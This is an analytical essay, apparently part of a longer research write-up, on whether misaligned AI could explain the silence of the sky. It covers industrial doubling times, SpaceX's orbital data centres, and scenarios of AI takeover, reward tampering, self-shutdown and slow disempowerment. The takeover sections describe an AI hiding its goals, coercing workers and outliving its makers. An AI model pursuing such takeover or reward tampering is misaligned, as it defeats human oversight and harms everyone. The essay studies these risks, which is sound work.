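Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double. The first uses American factories, which each year produce value worth about half their physical capital. If all that value went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years, or perhaps one with better management by AI. The second uses a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night. It might do $240,000 worth of work a year, and so pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of new factories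 and the difficulty of building them quickly raises this to about a year. Elsewhere in the note they settle on "a few years".

They then expect growth to speed up, because industries usually get cheaper with experience. On their middle estimate, the doubling time halves after every three doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take a year and a half in total, and so on, which leads to the absurd result that any number of doublings fits into six years. In their most aggressive case, robots end up doubling in less than a second. They therefore cap the speed by analogy with animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But robots would have to be built from ore, whereas laboratory flies are supplied with food.

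Forethought also interviewed Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, who reaches a similar figure from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He estimates that if labour were free, the economy could double roughly every year, even under heavy regulation. His estimate is not fully independent of Davidson and Hadshar's, because they credit him with helping to suggest the first of their two methods.

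There are good reasons to expect growth to be slower than a doubling every year. The world's stock of factory robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in about two years, but each was a small part of a large economy that could supply the steel, power and roads. In an industrial explosion, those have to double as well. Davidson and Hadshar concede that one slow-improving kind of machine or infrastructure could hold everything back, and that people may choose not to automate so much. Growth of 30 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years, seems a safer assumption, though it is still very fast by historical standards.

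The waste-heat ceiling also limits growth in their calculation. They assume that robots could use about 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, or 10¹⁶ watts, which is the same as Sagan's Type I. Beyond that, growth has to slow until industry can expand into space, where having to take apart asteroids or a planet for raw material limits it further. The times in the last column of the table are therefore lower bounds for each growth rate.

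Even so, automation shortens the time a civilisation spends with dangerous AI but no swarm. Suppose AI carries a constant 1% annual risk of silent collapse. Only about one civilisation in five million would survive the 1,540 years of the slow path, but 31% would survive 117 years and 64% would survive 44 years. The real risk would not be constant, and a rushed industrial expansion might well raise it. But a defender of the AI hypothesis cannot assume both that AI is powerful enough to end a civilisation and that industry keeps growing at only 2% a year for another fifteen centuries.

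Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI gaining control of new physical infrastructure. An AI that takes over this way already has robots and factories, which puts it close to the threshold in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* after which a civilisation's collapse need not be silent.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies are already planning to move some AI computing into space. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives their altitude as 500 to 2,000 kilometres and repeats SpaceX's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization".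 SpaceX told the FCC that the network would "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (Fortune, 2026).

These plans are ambitions, and SpaceX's application does not commit it to building a million satellites, because it asked the FCC to waive the usual deployment deadlines and the bond that normally backs them. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Files Federal Request To Launch 1 Million AI Data Center Satellites* raises doubts about cooling the hardware. It also reports a widespread belief that the number is a starting point for negotiation and that the constellation will probably be much smaller.

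Even the full million satellites would be a tiny step towards a Dyson swarm. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the first version of the satellite, which SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, carries about 120 kilowatts of computing. A million of them would use 120 gigawatts, roughly what Gurses's estimate implies for all the world's data centres in 2025, and about one part in three thousand trillion of the Sun's output. The plan's longest-range version has factories on the Moon and a launcher that would put up to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year. At that rate, humanity would pass Type I in ten years but need another 380 billion years to match the Sun's output. Launching a fixed number of satellites each year gives only linear growth, so reaching Type II in any reasonable time would require factories that build more factories.

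The plans show that, at least on Earth, AI is driving interest in orbital solar power. SpaceX wants solar power in orbit because AI already exists and uses a lot of electricity.

### Whether other species would follow the same order

One planet's history is weak evidence for a rule about all civilisations, but some parts of the argument apply more widely than others. The waste-heat ceiling should apply almost anywhere. Balbi and Lingam find that it hardly changes with the type of star, since the Kardashev level, K, depends on the logarithm of power, and it does not depend on how quickly a species grows. Intelligence also does not require a planet's worth of energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a species skilled enough at making small devices could in principle build thinking machines at a very low Kardashev level.

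The pace of computing is less certain. A species without coal or oil might industrialise slowly, and one that lives underwater might struggle with electronics for a very long time. But scarce fuel would also slow the growth of energy use, and a lag in computing would matter only if it lasted many centuries. If its energy use grew 2% a year, a species that started with humanity's present power use and no computers would have about 1,500 years to invent them before it reached its star's full output. If it never did, it would have to find a way to build the swarm without computer-controlled machines.

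Garrett's own comparison is more fragile because it requires AI to arrive before a self-sustaining settlement on a second world, and that order depends on the species' home planet and the worlds near it. A species on a small planet with weak gravity and a habitable moon close by might settle the moon within decades of its first rockets, long before it has advanced AI.

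## How misaligned AI could end or stall a civilisation and leave nothing to see

A silent collapse leaves nothing detectable expanding from the home system. It could happen in several ways, which require very different things of the AI. The AI might be too weak to outlive its makers, or it might defeat them and then stop. Or it might never attack anyone, and the civilisation might stop growing.

| How it ends | What the AI can do | What it can't or won't do | What remains |
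|---|---|---|---|
| War or plague | Help someone kill most of the population | Keep running without people | Ruins and probably survivors |
| Premature takeover | Defeat its makers | Supply its own power, chips and repairs | Ruins, dead machines and probably survivors |
| Victory, then a stop | Defeat its makers and run industry without them | Pursue anything further | Idle machinery |
| Slow stall | Run a society, prop it up or wear it down | Expand, or let its makers expand | A civilisation that stays at home, dwindles or falls apart |

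### War or plague while machines still need people

In Garrett's war scenario, AI weapons escalate a conflict until it destroys both the civilisation and its machines. Disease could have the same effect. In the model from *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the yearly risk that a civilisation ends depends on how many people are able to end it. An AI that taught virology to anyone who asked would raise that number. Once disease had ended the civilisation, the machines would soon stop because nobody would be running the power stations.

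Killing everyone is harder than these scenarios suggest. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer describes a project he proposed at RAND, an American research organisation, to work out how an AI could do it. The team concluded that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. People are too spread out, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of engineered diseases could kill almost everyone, but the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

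An AI that depends on people would struggle to cause their extinction. Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to do so: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people once society started to collapse. If the last of these is necessary, an AI that stops working when its makers' civilisation collapses cannot kill them all, and the civilisation stays silent only if the survivors never recover.

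The team's climate scenario may be an exception, since it doesn't seem to need an AI that can survive alone. Ordinary carbon emissions would not kill everyone, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. It would be very difficult for an AI to get this much made without anyone stopping it. But once the gases were in the air, the planet would keep heating even if every machine failed.

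### A takeover that comes too early

An AI that seized power deliberately would also depend on people to keep it running. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, published a reply arguing that an AI that did this today would probably doom itself too. Its data centres need electricity from a grid that people run and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and the supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated ever created. Each step depends on a few companies, and engineers learn many of the necessary skills from one another rather than from manuals.

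AI Impacts argues that even an AI clever enough to work out how to do all this itself could not be sure of succeeding without practice, and that people would spot an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could try to coerce or persuade the workers it needed, but there are many of them, spread all over the world. One reader objected that the post includes no attempt to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so misses some obvious partial solutions.

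AI Impacts offers this as a reason for an AI not to kill everyone before it can look after itself. AIs would have to make this mistake regularly to explain why we detect no other civilisations, and an AI that plans ahead has good reason to wait. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer's team, points out that people who have lost control of an AI will probably never regain it. The AI would then have billions of years to carry out its plans. It could use a small part of that time to build the robots and factories it lacked, and its activity after that could be detectable from other stars.

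A premature takeover therefore requires an AI that can defeat a civilisation strategically and either overlooks its own need for electricity or knows the risk but can't wait. In the second case, its makers might be about to replace it, or a rival AI might be about to move first, and a small chance of surviving alone could look better than none. This is easier to believe, but it requires such a deadline to fall before the AI is ready in one civilisation after another.

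Vermeer reports that by 2025 developers had observed AI capable of scheming and deception. This is relevant evidence because an AI would need to hide its actions to cause extinction. But it doesn't show that an AI could defeat a civilisation, or that an AI would strike before it could survive without one.

### How long AI is dangerous but dependent

War, plague and premature takeover all require AI that can destroy a civilisation but cannot yet survive without one. How likely these endings are depends partly on how long AI remains at that stage.

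In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a marker for when AI no longer needs humans. She calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. It would need robots already in place to run the mines, chip factories and power stations. An AI that knows how to maintain a power station still depends on people if they do all the work there. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years.

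Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), disagree by decades about when AI could do without people. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives a median estimate of 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%. He notes that robots still have clumsy hands and wear out quickly, while a human body can work for decades. He also suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks very intelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop microscopic machines that copy themselves.

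For 99 in 100 civilisations to collapse within ten years, the risk of collapse would have to be about 37% a year. Over 50 years, 9% a year would be enough. The second figure is easier to imagine, but both are very high, and a Great Filter may have to stop far more than 99 in 100.

The period could also end before AI is fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. If automation reduced that to a few thousand, an AI could bring down the rest of civilisation and keep a small workforce it had coerced or won over. Lee can imagine an AI directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doubts a few thousand would be enough, because the jobs are scattered around the world and somebody has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine there needs help.

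If AI never becomes self-sufficient, the danger has no natural end, and almost every civilisation would eventually suffer a disaster even if the yearly risk were small. But a civilisation whose machines always needed its help to keep running would struggle to build a Dyson swarm even without a disaster, so the limits of robotics would be enough to explain the missing swarms.

The length of this period probably also varies between species. On Earth, software is well ahead of robotics. A species that automated its mines and factories with simple machines before it developed general AI might have almost no period in which its AI was dangerous but dependent.

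### Whether the survivors would try again

Most of these collapses would leave survivors, so the explanation also requires that the survivors never rebuild. Luisa Rodriguez examined the chances of rebuilding in a draft from 2019 and 2020, including a bad case in which people return to hunting and gathering and have to repeat both the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Agriculture looks fairly likely to return, because people in several parts of the world developed it independently after the last ice age. The industrial revolution happened only once, though some historians think ancient Rome and Song dynasty China came close. Survivors would have fewer accessible natural resources than their ancestors had, but they would also have books, seeds, scrap metal and old engines to learn from.

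Rodriguez's best guess was that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on more pessimistic assumptions. Even 33,000 years is a very short delay in a Galaxy some 10 billion years old. She put the odds of recovery at 97% to 99.99%, but her calculation assumes that survivors will recover unless a natural disaster wipes them out first. She took the chance of such a disaster to be one in 870,000 each year.

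When Rodriguez published the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She also now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. An AI disaster that also wrecked the climate would therefore be a much better candidate for a collapse that leaves nothing to see than one that did not.

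The population might not recover either. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on recent work in population economics to argue that human populations do not automatically grow. The rapid growth of the last few hundred years may have been unusual, so a world with 1% of today's population might stay small or shrink further. It's unclear how much this applies after a collapse, because low birth rates today go with contraception, education and wealth, and survivors might lose much of all three.

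Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated repeated collapse and recovery in ten possible futures for humanity, each lasting 1,000 years. In their model, a civilisation steadily uses up its resources and collapses when they run out or when a random hazard, such as misaligned AI, strikes. It lies dormant, typically for decades, then regains some of its resources and starts growing again. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in all 200 runs, and the most fragile collapsed about ten times per run.

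The model can't be used to judge whether a real civilisation would recover, because recovery is built into its rules and its settings are not based on observation. But it does show why recovery is such a problem for the AI hypothesis: a civilisation that recovers gets another chance to expand. Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of ending in silent collapse. After ten independent attempts, only about 35% of civilisations would have failed every time. In practice the attempts would affect one another, since survivors might have less fuel but might also remember what AI did last time.

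Blanco and colleagues suggest that these interruptions could help explain the silence, because a civilisation is harder to detect if it is active only some of the time. The effect is small in their results. Even in the future with the longest interruptions, the civilisation was active 38% of the time, which would reduce the number of civilisations we could detect at any moment by a factor of less than three. The interruptions also would not hide a Dyson swarm that remained in orbit after its builders collapsed.

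### An AI that wins and then stops

A self-sufficient AI could avoid the problem of survivors by killing everyone. To leave the sky silent, it would then have to stop.

The usual arguments for fearing AI suggest that a misaligned AI would leave something to see. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, explains that these arguments rest on the ideas that an AI can be highly intelligent whatever its goals are, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and remove obstacles. In the standard example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their atoms into paperclips. That AI would have no reason to stop at one planet, since there is more material elsewhere.

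A misaligned AI with a limited goal, such as making a million paperclips, might stop once it had made them. But if it wanted to be as certain as possible that it had made a million, it could keep recounting them, building better counting instruments and guarding the pile. It would stop only if it accepted being probably finished, and an AI like that would have little reason to kill anyone in the first place. AI Impacts makes a similar point about AI without long-term goals, which may not care about its own survival but also has less reason to seize everything it can.

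An AI might also tamper with its own reward. Developers train many AI systems with a reward signal, a number that goes up when the system does what they want. An AI that cared only about this number might take control of it, set it to the maximum and lose interest in its original task. It would still have a reason to get rid of its makers, because they might reset the number. But if it wanted to keep its reward for as long as possible, it would also need power, spare parts and protection from asteroids, and eventually a way to escape its dying star. An AI that wanted only a high reward now might ignore all that, but then it's not clear why it would plan a war to prevent a later reset.

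Finally, the AI might switch itself off. Two military AIs might have orders to destroy the enemy and then shut down, and both might succeed. Or an AI might have the goal of being switched off, and kill its makers because they keep turning it back on. Shutdown fits the silence better than the other versions because it gives the AI both a reason to kill and a reason to stop. But it requires a very specific mistake, and there is no obvious reason why most civilisations would make it. The automated industry would also have to stop, because simpler machines might otherwise keep repairing and copying themselves without the AI.

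In *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raiden (2016) suggested that the AI might break down instead. Its goals might contradict one another, change whenever it examined them, or stop making sense as it learned more about the world. Most AIs with such faults would crash, but a few might become powerful first and destroy their makers and themselves.

A reader replied that a powerful AI could launch simple self-replicating probes before it broke down, and that at least one of many such AIs surely would have done so. Some of the AI's makers might also survive and use its inventions to travel into space. Raiden answered that an unstable AI would gain access to nuclear weapons and other destructive technology long before it could build such probes. A probe capable of colonising the Galaxy might also be intelligent enough to break down in the same way. This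 assumes that AIs become less stable as they become more capable. The reverse seems at least as likely, because an AI that could redesign itself might also find and fix its faults.

### A stall without a massacre

A civilisation could also fail to expand while everyone stayed alive. A government might use AI to fix its society in place permanently, and ban settlements in space because it could not control them. AI makes this more plausible, since an AI ruler need not die or hand power to a successor, and could watch everyone all the time. But the ban would have to last a very long time. If the chance of someone breaking it were 1 in 10,000 each year, it would have only a 50% chance of lasting 7,000 years. For a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 billion.

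Kasirzadeh describes a less deliberate route. She contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use and economic instability, add up over a long time. They gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

This fits the absence of visible alien civilisations better than a takeover does in one respect, because no AI has to become powerful enough to rule, and the machines could fail along with the society that maintains them. But the account does not rule out survivors rebuilding, and permanent ruin is harder to explain when the planet and much of its equipment are intact.

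*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a different kind of slow failure, in which AI gradually replaces people in work, culture and government. Institutions then need less human support and stop serving human interests. This could happen without any single breakthrough in AI or any hostile AI, and it would be a catastrophe for the people involved. However, it would leave behind a working economy run by AI. The paper's argument doesn't explain why that economy would stop growing, and the competition that displaced people might also lead it to expand into space.

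*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that harms would reinforce one another without meaningful opposition from people. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, and different countries to adopt it at different speeds. This is a serious problem for any explanation of the silence based on gradual decline, because one region that resisted could eventually expand on its own. Resistance could make things worse, though. Jedlička also argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause major social upheaval before the technology arrives. That upheaval might lead to a war that ends a civilisation early.

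In Dougan's depopulation hypothesis, a civilisation gradually dies out because people have too few children, and its AI is not misaligned. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. Dougan expects it to level off at about 1.35, below the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. He projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, then fall to 10 million by about 2550 and 10,000 around the year 3000. Worsening conditions might persuade people to have more children, but he expects AI and other machines to keep life too comfortable for that to happen. He also assumes that the machines will remain tools and stop working when the last people die.

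The projection applies one birth rate to the whole world for centuries. But groups that have more children would make up a growing share of the shrinking population, which could eventually raise the average birth rate again.

The assumption about machines is even harder to accept. A shrinking population would have a strong reason to automate any work it could no longer do, and nearly a thousand years to make its machines self-sufficient, about twenty times as long as Lee's median estimate. Dougan argues that machines are unlikely to become conscious and take over because there is no sign that this has happened elsewhere in the universe. But his hypothesis is meant to explain the absence of machine civilisations, so he cannot also use that absence as evidence that machines will remain tools.

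### Rough odds

The likelihood of any of these endings is very hard to estimate. In June 2026 the researcher Gavin Leech gave rough figures of 20%, 5% and 2% for three silent routes, which he called made up. If these are the chances for a single civilisation, they add up to at most 27%. That would be an alarming risk for humanity, but at least 73% of civilisations would still get past AI or fail in some other way.

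## The objection that an AI which replaced its makers would itself be visible

Most people who worry about an AI takeover picture a misaligned superintelligence that defeats its makers and then uses the matter and energy around it for its own purposes. If this had happened often elsewhere, we should be able to see the results. Many people who take the danger from AI seriously therefore think such a takeover is a poor explanation of the Fermi paradox.

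### Where the objection comes from

Katja Grace raised the problem in 2010, while finishing an undergraduate thesis at the Australian National University. The thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applied several rules for reasoning from one's own existence and concluded that human extinction is a greater danger than people would otherwise think. That made it important to know which disasters could be a late filter, and Grace argued that an expanding AI could not be one. She made this argument in "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters", a follow-up to her summary of the thesis, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*. A light cone here is the region of space and time that anything leaving Earth could ever reach.

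Hanson passed on her point in *Beware Future Filters* (2010). If powerful misaligned AI were a common end for civilisations, he wrote, "we'd see the paperclips out there". He then picked out the possible catastrophes that would leave nothing to see: engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change, a totalitarian government that ends growth, hostile aliens, and self-replicating machines that spread only slowly. These all seemed unlikely to him, and he doubted they would stop other primates or mammals from evolving intelligence again. So either the whole filter is behind us, which he thought most likely, or some disaster that leaves nothing to see is far worse than it looks.

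Hanson's test rules out only an AI that expands. AI could still help to cause several of the disasters he kept.

In another post, Hanson wrote that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". ("Unfriendly AI", or UFAI, is an older name for misaligned AI.) Gregory Lewis expanded that remark into *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, which appeared on LessWrong by the end of 2012. Lewis pointed out that an AI that kills its makers and then spreads between the stars is itself lasting and expanding, so it has passed the Great Filter.

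Eliezer Yudkowsky commented under the post that misaligned AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle. As far as he could recall, nobody at the Singularity Institute, the AI research group he co-founded, had ever thought otherwise. Another comment suggested that critics had assumed people who fear AI must believe any argument that makes it look more dangerous.

### Why an AI would want more than one planet

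The objection depends on the assumption that an AI which replaced its makers would go on to expand. The usual reason for thinking so is instrumental convergence, an idea developed by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. AIs with very different goals would have reasons to seek many of the same things as means to those goals. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems needs computers, and one whose goal is to make paperclips needs metal. Both need energy and can do more with more of it.

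This matters for the Fermi paradox because an AI with an open-ended goal would give up almost all the available energy by staying on its home planet. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of some 250 billion stars in the Galaxy.

The argument is weaker for goals that an AI can achieve at home. In the comments on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014), another LessWrong post, one reader found it implausible that a powerful AI would stay local, because energy is useful for nearly any goal. Another replied that energy from other stars would arrive far too late to help with a local task. *The Dark Planet* argues that even an AI with an open-ended goal might hide if it feared older and stronger rivals. But a defender of the AI hypothesis has to explain why AIs would stay local or hide in one civilisation after another.

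### What expansion would cost

An AI would need only a weak reason to expand if expansion took few resources. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), then researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to work out how few it could take. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can. An AI that can run an industrial economy without its makers already nearly meets the second assumption.

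They start by building a Dyson swarm out of Mercury. A sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Spreading half the planet's mass over that area would give 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

The energy to take Mercury apart comes from the swarm itself. Construction begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface, which turn a third of the sunlight into usable power. A tenth of that power is used to launch material into space, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. Turning the material into collectors and putting them in the right orbits takes five years. On these figures, one square kilometre of panels could launch about 5 million tonnes in five years, enough for roughly 670 square kilometres of new collectors, which would send power back to Mercury to launch more. Armstrong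 and Sandberg calculate that the planet would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

They say the details hardly matter as long as the growth is exponential. A swarm growing by only 30% a year would take about 146 years to get from one square kilometre to full size.

The 31-year estimate still looks too optimistic because waste heat would limit industry on Mercury. In this scheme, nine tenths of the energy goes into processing material or is lost. If all of that became heat on Mercury, dismantling the planet would take about 120,000 years without heating the surface above 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C). Processing the ore in orbit or using thinner collectors would shorten this. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the real design to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Under the same heat limit, launching enough metal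 for the film alone would take about 400 years. So a swarm might take centuries or longer to build, but even 120,000 years is very short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

The swarm would then power the launch of self-replicating probes. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that the part which copies itself could weigh 30 grams, including its AI and its manipulator arms. This is speculative, though a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, which comes from a detailed design of 1980. A fixed launcher, such as a very long electromagnetic gun, accelerates the probe, so it has to carry only the fuel it needs to slow down. They compare three kinds of braking rocket:

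| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes |

The last column gives how long the whole swarm would take to launch probes at every galaxy within reach, including spares in case some hit dust on the way. The six hours for fusion give the paper its title. With the 500-tonne version, the times rise to between 938 and 11,400 years.

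Armstrong and Sandberg name two assumptions as the most vulnerable, the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dust grains large enough to destroy it. For the fastest probes and the most distant galaxies, R is about 31, which they round up to 40. Because ρ is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise R to about 700 trillion.

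Neither problem matters much inside our own Galaxy, where slower probes would do. Suppose an AI sent the 500-tonne machine to each of the Galaxy's 250 billion stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with a fusion rocket to brake. By Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency figures, this would take about a month of one swarm's output. The probes and their fuel would together weigh about a millionth as much as Mercury, and the AI could build far fewer at home if they copied themselves on the way.

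An expanding AI might also have come from another galaxy. By one estimate, probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. If that is right, there are far more places where such an AI could have started, yet none seems to have reached us.

Armstrong and Sandberg also ask why a civilisation would expand. Some groups might want to settle the universe, and others might want to escape a government they dislike. The government might expand first to stop them. Expansion also protects a civilisation against local disasters and prevents rivals from taking the same resources. The reasons that depend on disagreement may not apply to an AI that rules alone, and it could decide to stay at home more easily than billions of people could. But it would still have to consider disasters and possible rivals.

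Even if an AI could easily reach us, we might not notice it. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that a civilisation would find it only slightly harder to spread discreetly than openly, and that we would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson sphere in a distant galaxy. Their calculation shows that the resources needed to spread would not keep an AI at home, but it doesn't show how conspicuous the AI would be.

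### How much the silence tells us

We can write the objection as a short formula. Let s be the chance that a civilisation at our stage survives and expands visibly, r the chance that its AI replaces it, and v the chance that an AI which has done so expands visibly. The chance that the civilisation leads to anything we could see is

q = s + r × v

A takeover helps to explain the silence only if v is small. Suppose that, without AI, 90 civilisations in 100 would die quietly and 10 would expand. If expanding AIs replace 30 of the 90 before they die, 40 in 100 produce something visible, and the silence becomes harder to explain. This is why Yudkowsky said that misaligned AI makes the puzzle worse. If the AIs instead replace civilisations that would have expanded anyway, q stays the same and only the colonists differ.

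Even a small chance of an expanding AI adds up over many civilisations. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations reached our stage, long enough ago and near enough for us to see what followed, and that each had an independent 1% chance of producing an expanding AI. The chance that none of them did is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. Someone who had thought it equally likely that there were 1,000 such civilisations or none should now favour none by about 23,000 to one. (The calculation assumes that we would see the expansion before it reached us, which might not be true of an AI that spread at nearly the speed of light.)

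That result is so lopsided because the example treats the 1% as known. In reality, we don't know whether AIs tend to expand at all, and whatever makes one stay at home might apply to all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that AI never expands anywhere, and an even chance that each civilisation has the 1% risk. To keep things simple, suppose too that no makers ever expand by themselves. There are then four possibilities, which start out equally likely:

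| Possibility | Before looking at the sky | After finding it silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 other civilisations, and AI sometimes expands | 25% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 other civilisations, and AI never expands | 25% | 33% |
| No other civilisations, and AI sometimes expands | 25% | 33% |
| No other civilisations, and AI never expands | 25% | 33% |

The silence almost rules out the first possibility, but it doesn't help us distinguish between the other three. The probability that there were 1,000 other civilisations therefore falls from 50% to 33%, as does the probability that AI sometimes expands.

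The table also shows why Lewis thought that two common beliefs conflict. One is that many civilisations reached our stage and then failed, and the other is that expanding AI is a major danger. If both were true, some of those civilisations would have produced an expanding AI, and we should see it. Confidence that many civilisations failed after reaching our stage is therefore a reason to doubt the danger from expanding AI. Anyone still confident of that danger should expect that few civilisations got this far, which would put most of the filter behind us.

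### When two alarms are better than one

James Miller of Smith College starts from the same conflict in *When two existential risks are better than one* (2018). He describes a late filter and misaligned AI as anti-correlated risks, meaning that the more likely one is, the less likely the other. He uses Bayesian models, which update probabilities as evidence comes in, for a case where humanity faces at most one of the two dangers but has evidence for both. He argues that we should then possibly be more hopeful about our long-term survival than if we had convincing evidence for only one.

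A medical comparison makes this less odd. Suppose nobody can have two particular diseases at once, and a laboratory tells you that you have one of them. You have good reason to worry. If it then tells you that you also have the other, at least one result must be wrong, and you might start to doubt everything it has told you.

A simple model can illustrate this, using made-up figures rather than Miller's own. Suppose that, before any evidence, there is an 80% chance that humanity is safe, a 10% chance that a late filter will destroy it and a 10% chance that misaligned AI will. Suppose also that our methods for detecting these dangers have a 50% chance of being sound. If they are sound, they raise an alarm for any real danger and no other. If they are unsound, they raise each alarm at random.

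The chance of survival is 57% if we get an alarm only about the filter or only about AI. If we get both alarms, our methods must be unsound, so we learn nothing from them and the chance goes back to 80%.

The result holds only if the two alarms come from the same doubtful source. Suppose instead that they come from independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if its danger is real as if it isn't. The first piece then lowers the chance of survival from 80% to 42%, and the second lowers it to 29%. The second piece makes the filter less likely, but only by making death from AI more likely.

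The second alarm could be good news in another way. A late filter would have to destroy almost every civilisation that reaches it, whereas an expanding AI could be a serious danger and still spare half of all civilisations. If you already had overwhelming evidence for a late filter, learning that AI can expand would be a relief, because the silence would then suggest that few civilisations reached that filter.

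The case for AI risk rests mostly on how developers train AI and how it behaves, while the case for a late filter rests mostly on astronomy, biology and disputed rules of probability. Doubts about one therefore do not easily carry over to the other. This makes Miller's "possibly" important, and having both fears is not in itself a reason for comfort.

### What the objection leaves open

None of this rules out the silent collapses in which the machines fail along with their makers, or win and then stop, because v is then zero. Because of the objection, a defender of the AI hypothesis has to rely on endings like these and give up the more familiar story in which a superintelligence takes over and uses the whole planet.

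The silence does not show that AI is safe either, though *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another LessWrong post, comes close to arguing that it does. The post reasons that, unless humanity is unique, something must limit a civilisation's growth before it gets much further than ours, and that this limit could be self-destruction but not an AI that consumes resources without bound. It concludes that there is no good reason to worry about the conventional kind of AI catastrophe, but plenty of reason to worry about the Great Filter.

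The weak point is "unless humanity is unique". If no other civilisation within view has ever built advanced AI, the silence is not evidence about what happens to those that do. In the table above, the chance that AI sometimes expands is still 50% if we are alone. Someone who was already 99% sure that we are alone should lower their overall estimate only from 50% to 49.7%. Lewis made the same reservation. Perhaps a planet has one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life then has one chance in ten of surviving the AI it builds. AI would then be a terrible risk, yet the sky would look as it does now. In the version of the post on his own site, *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), Lewis still calls the silence substantial evidence for lowering AI's share of the total risk, but it is substantial only for people who had thought civilisations were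 common.

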